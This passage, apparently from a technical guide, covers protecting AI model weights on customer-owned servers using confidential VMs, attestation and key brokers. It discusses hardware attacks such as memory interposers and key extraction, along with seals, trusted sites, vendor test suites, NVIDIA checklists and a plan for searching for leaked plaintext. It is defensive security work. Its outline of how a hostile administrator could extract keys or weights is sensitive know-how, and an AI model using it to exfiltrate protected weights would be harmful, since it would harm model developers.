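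A broker that accepts only listed processors does not stop an administrator who owns the server, because his processor is on the list. He can extract the key from that processor or fit a DDRop board next to it, and the broker's identity check will still pass.

Intel has designed a related mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. At the time of the forum post on physical integrity, the tools were not yet available and AMD had announced no equivalent. Such an endorsement has the same limit as TEE Anchor, since a hostile customer could sign a true statement about his own server. A factory reset gives the processor a new identity, so endorsements of the old one no longer count. This would help after a suspected theft, but the developer would still need someone honest to carry out the reset.

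Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain and TEE projects, sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider has a given machine. Each processor needs its own check, and only this basic level of verification was operating when the post appeared. A witness can confirm that a server was in the right rack on the day of the visit, but not that the owner left it untouched afterwards.

### Seals, sensors and custody

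A developer could deliver the server in a sealed cabinet and inspect the seals regularly. That would deter a cautious customer, but inspections reveal tampering only after it has happened. If an administrator opens the cabinet the day after an inspection and copies a 32-byte key, the developer may not find out for a month, and can't undo the copying. Servers also need repairs, such as replacing a failed memory module. If the person doing the repair works for the customer, the customer has an innocent explanation for a broken seal.

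Hardware that reacts to tampering is better than hardware that only records it. A cabinet could cut the power and erase the keys when someone opens it. The owner would have to defeat the sensors first, but he has time to study them and perhaps a second cabinet to experiment on.

AMD is building some of this protection into specialised chips for uses such as defence and industrial equipment, but not into the EPYC processors that run CVMs. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a sensor layer, bonded to the back of the chip, that monitors for physical attacks and prevents start-up if someone tampers with it or removes it. AMD does not expect to have samples until the second half of 2027 and concedes that the chips are not tamper-proof. The layer protects the chip itself, whereas an interposer attacks the connection between the chip and its memory.

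### Keeping the server at a trusted site

The developer can insist that the server stay in a data centre run by a company it trusts. This is the most effective measure available today against an administrator who owns the server, because it keeps him away from the machine. The contract must also rule out unsupervised visits, since many data centres let customers visit equipment they own, and 15 minutes alone with the server would be enough to defeat this protection.

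The broker also needs proof that the request comes from that site. When the forum post appeared, a TDX report from Google's cloud did not provide this proof, because Google had not signed any part of it. Someone could run Google's published firmware at home and produce a report that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure does add its own signature, but this relies on a proprietary software layer that outsiders can't fully check. A trusted site also leaves the developer exposed to the site's staff, and to governments that can order its operator to cooperate and keep quiet. Nor does it meet the needs of a customer who wants the model on its own premises.

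### Redesigning memory encryption

Only new hardware can remove the two weaknesses. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors. Intel recommends the cryptographic integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode adds a check value but neither randomness nor freshness, and DDRop's forged measurement shows that serious attacks are still possible with it.

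*SecDDR* (2022) proposes adding freshness to ordinary server memory. The processor and the memory module would keep synchronised counters and use them to encrypt the check values that travel between them, so a replayed value would no longer match. This would require a small amount of new circuitry in some of the memory chips, and the paper reports a negligible loss of performance. The design's security doesn't depend on the rest of the module, which matters when the attacker may have supplied it. But makers of both processors and memory would have to cooperate. And since the design protects only the check values, an attacker using a method like TEE.fail could presumably still build a dictionary if the data itself were encrypted deterministically.

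A narrower change might come sooner. Chip makers could reserve the high-overhead protection for a small region of memory that holds keys, page tables and attestation records, much as SGX did within its 512 MB. The loader would have to keep the data key and its private key there too, because Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker can take an application's keys directly. The weights could stay in ordinary encrypted memory, where a dictionary is of little use against them. None of this would help a customer's existing server, which will have both weaknesses for as long as it runs.

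## Testing the protection on the target machine

A developer may still ship the weights to a server with those weaknesses, perhaps because it is in a guarded building. The rest of the protection still has to work, and a set-up mistake can expose the weights without any attack on the hardware. For example, the broker might never check the GPU's mode, or the inference server might save a decrypted copy of the model to one of the host's disks.

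Three kinds of evidence can help find such mistakes. Protocol tests show whether the broker's software refuses bad requests, and they can run on invented data. Attestation shows which processor, GPU, firmware and start-up code a real server has. A search from the host's side shows whether decrypted weights turn up where the administrator can read them. A supplier could call any of these "validation", so a developer should ask which one the supplier carried out.

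### Protocol tests on invented data

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest comes with a suite of 91 checks, which cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the program's handling of the key afterwards, and models derived from the original. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that all 91 passed. According to Help Net Security, the suite's four levels contain 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks.

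Siddique also ran a small public example. The broker released a placeholder key in response to a request with an approved measurement. It then refused a request with a different measurement and reported that the measurement was not on the accepted list. According to Help Net Security, the broker and the program requesting the key run in one ordinary Python process, without a TEE.

This is a sensible way to test the broker's logic because a developer can repeat it in seconds after every code change. It could catch a bug like the one in Cocos AI, which accepted reports with an empty user field. But the suite's processor reports chain to invented root certificates. The suite also skips the cryptographic verification of GPU reports, so a broker that accepted any GPU signature could pass all 91 checks. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not independent certification.

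The suite also provides only weak evidence that keys are erased. The manifest requires a program to renew its permission regularly, and to stop serving and wipe the key if the permission lapses. Siddique warns that a state change in Python can't establish that a production system has cleared its memory. For example, a program could mark the key as deleted but leave all 32 bytes in memory.

OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs are better evidence than the test suite, but this is the company's own account, and a customer's server may have different firmware and settings. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files, which is evidence that the build is reproducible.

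### Recording what the server is

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* is a template for recording a tested configuration. It requires a record of the hardware for every deployment, because the security claim depends on it. The table gives some of the entries in NVIDIA's virtual-machine example. The last column, which is not part of the template, shows where a developer who distrusts the administrator can get the same information.

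| Item | NVIDIA's example | Evidence that doesn't depend on the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and its firmware | Two AMD EPYC 9555; SEV-SNP firmware 1.55 or later | The processor's signed report |
| GPU, its firmware and its mode | Eight RTX PRO 6000; confidential mode on | The GPU's signed report |
| Host kernel and hypervisor | Linux 6.14.0-37 or 6.17 and later; QEMU 9.2.1 | None |
| Virtual firmware that starts the CVM | OVMF, August 2024 release | The CVM's measurement |
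| Guest image | Ubuntu 24.04, with a hash to confirm | The CVM's measurement, if it covers the disk |
| GPU driver | Version 580 or later, in the guest only | The same |

Many entries carry a note to confirm the value on the machine because published values can be wrong, as the processor entry shows. NVIDIA writes "AMD EPYC 9555 (Genoa)", but Genoa is AMD's fourth generation of EPYC processors, the 9004 series. AMD's *New EPYC processors deliver record breaking performance and efficiency* (2024) lists the 9555 in the fifth generation, the 9005 series, which is named Turin and has Zen 5 cores. Another NVIDIA page is also inconsistent, since its list of software components names only the 9004 and 7003 series for AMD, but the server NVIDIA validated has two EPYC 9555s.

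The wrong name could lead to a wrong release policy, because the two generations have different minimum firmware versions. A developer who believed the label would apply Genoa's minimum, and the broker could refuse to send keys to a fully patched EPYC 9555. This would delay the customer but wouldn't expose any weights. Lowering Genoa's minimum to get around the refusal would be more dangerous, because the broker would then send keys to real Genoa servers that lack the Fabricked patch.

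Two servers recorded as running Ubuntu 24.04 may differ in whether they can start a CVM. NVIDIA's template allows Ubuntu 24.04 on the host, but NVIDIA explains elsewhere that the standard packages for that version lack complete host support for SEV-SNP. The template has an entry for the origin of the QEMU build, which would reveal the difference.

Reading a value with a command on the host can catch a mistake in a document, but a dishonest administrator can make that command print anything. For the processor, GPU and guest, the release policy should therefore use only the signed reports. The host's kernel and hypervisor have no such report, but the protection isn't supposed to depend on them. Recording their versions still helps with repeating a test later.

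### Faults that must end in a refusal

The four successful results in NVIDIA's virtual-machine example show only that an approved server can get a key and answer requests. A broker that gave the key to everyone would produce the same results. NVIDIA's Kubernetes template also requires tests with deliberate faults. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* has a fuller list of these tests for virtual machines, which use a harmless sample key.

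| Fault that the tester introduces | Why the system must fail closed |
|---|---|
| Altered guest image | The new image could copy the decrypted weights to the host |
| Changed launch settings, such as the virtual firmware or number of processors | The CVM could start in a state that nobody has reviewed |
| GPU's confidential mode off | The host could read the weights in the GPU's memory |
| Expired or missing certificates or revocation data | The verifier can't tell whether the manufacturer has stopped trusting a chip |
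| Key service down | The administrator can cause this by blocking the network, so he could trigger any fallback whenever he liked |
| Key disabled by the developer | A saved key would let the server ignore the withdrawal |
| Attempted login, debugging or memory dump | The weights are already decrypted, so refusing the next key request would be too late |

NVIDIA asks testers to keep evidence of each refusal, such as the verifier's reason, the key's identifier and the policy version. The reason matters because an altered image may receive no key either because the broker rejected its measurement or because the image failed to start. The tester should therefore change one thing at a time, then rerun the approved image to confirm that it still gets the key.

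The tester also needs to know which component blocked an attempt, because the administrator can remove checks from software on the host. For the GPU test, NVIDIA accepts a failure at launch, at attestation or at key release. The launch software runs on the host, so a tester should turn off its checks and confirm that the broker still withholds the key. Similarly, if QEMU, the hypervisor software, blocks a memory dump, the administrator can install a version that allows it. A better test is to make the dump and check whether it contains only encrypted data.

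NVIDIA's Kubernetes version of *Appendix E* adds tests that try to run commands in the container, start a privileged container or attach to the program from the host. A test passes if any of several components, including Kubernetes itself, refuses the attempt. But a hostile administrator controls the cluster's settings, so only a refusal by the guest is evidence of protection against him.

Neither list includes a test with outdated firmware on the server, although NVIDIA mentions this among the events that operators should plan for. Both lists also omit a replayed report, a GPU report from another server and a report with the attacker's public key attached. A developer should add all four tests, since each one checks a separate term of the release rule.

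Neither list includes a test for altered model files. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing for AI, points out that attestation covers the state at launch, but the weights load from disk afterwards. Tinfoil therefore adds to the measured system a single hash covering all the weights, and code that checks every read against it. For a sealed bundle, a tester can change one byte of an encrypted chunk, swap two chunks, or supply last year's complete bundle. The server should refuse to answer requests in all three cases.

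### An outside assessment of TDX with an H100

In April 2025, the Greek security company CENSUS published *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, which describes its tests of early-access confidential GPU servers on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. CENSUS wanted to know whether a customer could check the processor and GPU together.

To test the processor's attestation, CENSUS built an Ubuntu image, calculated the measurements it should produce, started it on Google's machine and compared them with the attestation report. One of the four registers that record the start-up process matched. Others remained at zero, as CENSUS had expected for this kind of image. CENSUS did not try to predict the register that is hardest to reproduce. It could reproduce the measurement of the guest's firmware with a tool from Google, but Google didn't publish the firmware's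 source code, so a match confirmed which file had started but not what the file does.

CENSUS rebuilt from source the Intel program that signs TDX reports and got the same hash as Intel's version. It had no way to do this for the TDX module, which keeps the hypervisor out of the CVM's memory, so users had to take the module's expected measurement on trust.

Intel's service for checking a processor and GPU in one step didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself:

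1. The client sent a random number to the CVM, which generated a key pair and a certificate.
2. The processor signed a report containing the random number and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checked the report, then opened an encrypted connection to the CVM and made sure that it used the same certificate.
4. The CVM checked that the GPU was in full confidential mode, had NVIDIA's service verify it, and sent the signed result to the client.

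This arrangement is weaker than the release rule in one respect. The GPU's report isn't hashed into the processor's report, and the CVM chooses the GPU's challenge, so the client relies on the program in the CVM to request the report from the right GPU. Relying on the program is reasonable only if the processor's measurements cover it.

CENSUS also found that the GPU's attestation covers the firmware that the NVIDIA driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the keys for the connection between the CVM and the GPU, and the attestation would still correctly show that the GPU's firmware was genuine. The processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver, for example through a verified disk image.

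The CENSUS assessment also advises clients to compare the token from Intel's verification service with the original report. During the tests, CENSUS found an apparently unintentional bug in this process and reported it to Intel. The assessment notes that Intel could sign a false report without breaking the certificate chain, because it can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key. Attacker 5, the insider, could do this, and no test of the server would reveal it.

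CENSUS also ran into more ordinary obstacles. It couldn't start the machines through Google's usual web page or command-line tool. NVIDIA driver 565 crashed the guest's kernel, but version 550, the one in the deployment guide, didn't. CENSUS also couldn't divide the GPU between several users and never found out why. A script for rebuilding Intel's software could reuse an old build environment and so produce a different result.

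CENSUS concludes that attestation and isolation generally work as intended. Its evidence is good for attestation but much weaker for isolation, because it rented the machine from Google and didn't control the host, so it couldn't look for the CVM's data from outside.

### Searching for a dummy model

Looking from outside requires a server that the developer controls completely and a model whose loss would do no harm. NVIDIA's checklist includes a harmless sample key and model for testing. The following plan illustrates how a developer could use them, but it is not based on published results.

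The developer makes a 70 GB dummy model, the same size as the example, and fills it with random numbers. The dummy contains a 24-byte marker every 2,048 bytes. Each marker consists of a random 16-byte tag, which is the same in every marker, and an 8-byte position number. There are about 34 million markers, or 8,192 in each 16 MiB chunk. They are close enough together that any complete 4 KB page of the decrypted model contains at least one whole marker, even if the loader has shifted the data. The position number shows which part of the model has leaked.

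False alarms are not a concern. In 10 TB of unrelated data, the chance of finding the tag by accident is roughly:

10^13 ÷ 2^128 ≈ 3 × 10^−26

The developer encrypts the dummy model as usual and loads it in the approved guest, with the CVM and GPU protection turned on. The tester then searches as root on the host. The search has to cover each whole disk, including free space and swap, as well as the host's memory, the buffers shared with the GPU, any GPU memory the host can reach, logs, console output and crash reports. The tester should also look for the dummy's 32-byte data key, which would be more useful to a thief than any single page of weights.

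A search after loading would miss plaintext that exists for only a few seconds. NVIDIA's validated server has about 1,511 GB of usable memory. At an assumed 10 GB per second, one search of it takes two and a half minutes, but the model might load in 20 seconds. The tester can get around this by having the hypervisor pause the CVM at random moments during loading and searching while it is stopped. If a buffer holds plaintext for a fraction *f* of the loading time, the chance of missing it in all *n* pauses is:

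chance of missing it = (1 − f)^n

If a buffer holds plaintext one-tenth of the time, the chance of missing the plaintext is about 12 per cent with 20 pauses and about 1 per cent with 44. Searching the memory 44 times would take just under two hours.

Finding no markers is evidence of protection only if the search can detect them when they are present. The tester therefore repeats the search with the same image in an ordinary virtual machine and the GPU's confidential mode off. A separate test broker supplies the dummy's key for this run, since the real broker should refuse to release it. Some places may contain no markers even without the protection, so the tester plants a few on each disk and in each log to check that the search finds them.

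| Place that the host can read | Expected with protection off | Expected with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Guest's memory | Millions of markers | None |
| Buffers shared with the GPU | Markers during loading | None |
| GPU memory | Markers | None |
| Disks and swap | Planted markers, and any the guest wrote | Planted markers only |
| Logs, console output and crash reports | Planted markers, and any the guest wrote | Planted markers only |

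The unprotected run also shows roughly how much the search misses. If the guest stages the whole model in tmpfs and the tester finds only 30 million markers there, the search is missing about 12 per cent of that copy. The search can also miss plaintext if the inference server converts 8-bit weights to 16-bit ones or rearranges them for the GPU, because the markers no longer look the same. The tester should convert the dummy separately and search for samples of the result too.

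Searching after one normal start is not enough, because many leaks follow a failure. The tester should also crash the inference server, fill its temporary storage, and kill the CVM without warning and restart it, repeating the search after each test. In a driver crash like the one CENSUS experienced, a badly configured guest could write its memory to an unencrypted disk.

The developer should also act as a hostile administrator by changing anything that the host controls and attestation doesn't measure, such as settings folders and disk headers, and then repeating the search for readable data. A search without this tampering would probably have found nothing in the eight systems in which Trail of Bits found flawed disk encryption, because the guest wrote readable data only after the host had tampered with the disk.

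If the search finds plaintext in an unprotected run but none in a protected one, the protected guest didn't leave recognisable plaintext in the places searched, under the conditions tested. The search doesn't test whether secrets leak through timing or whether an attacker can interpret the ciphertext. The developer also can't rely on the customer to report the result, since a dishonest administrator would claim to have found nothing either way. It makes more sense for the developer to search its own server of the same hardware model and use attestation to confirm that the customer's server has the same guest image, firmware and GPU mode.

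### When to test again

A passed test applies only to the versions the developer tested. NVIDIA lists the changes that require action before the broker releases real keys again. The last column of the table below adds the tests from this section that seem worth repeating.

| Change | What NVIDIA requires | Worth repeating as well |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, host kernel, GPU driver or confidential-computing software | Check that the combination is still supported and update the reference values | Fault tests; the dummy-model search after a firmware or driver change |
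| Guest image or inference server | Record and approve the new measurements, and keep the old ones for a rollback | The full dummy-model search |
| Model or its key | Register the new files and retire the old key | A request for the old key; the search if the file format has changed |
| Verifier or key service | Run tests with and without faults, and check the audit records | Replayed and mismatched reports |
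| Emergency stop of key release | Record who ordered it, why, what it affected and how to approve recovery | A check of whether CVMs already running also stop |

NVIDIA explicitly requires fault tests only after a change to the verifier or key service. That is too narrow for a sealed bundle, because a new version of the inference server might start saving converted models to disk even though the broker still works correctly.

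A developer may need old measurements to roll back a faulty update, but while they stay on the approved list, the administrator can start an old guest image with a known flaw and still receive the key. It is safer to store them elsewhere and approve one again only when a rollback is necessary.

NVIDIA's list doesn't include repairs. A replacement processor or GPU appears in the attestation reports as a different device, so the broker can refuse it until someone approves the change. The reports don't identify a new memory module in this way, and a dishonest technician could use a repair to fit an interposer.

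### Attacks that testing can't exclude

Even a server that passes every test could still lose the weights to an attack that the tests didn't attempt:

- Undisclosed flaws in the processor, GPU or firmware, such as Fabricked in the summer of 2025.
- An interposer that the administrator fits after the test.
- Reports forged with a stolen attestation key.
- Side channels, apart from the known ones that a tester can try.
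- Bugs and hidden functions in the approved software. Siddique notes that if an attested program has an approved function for exporting the weights, it still has that function after attestation. A rare request might trigger something similar by accident.
- Insiders at the key service or a hardware vendor.
- Keys that someone copied before the test.
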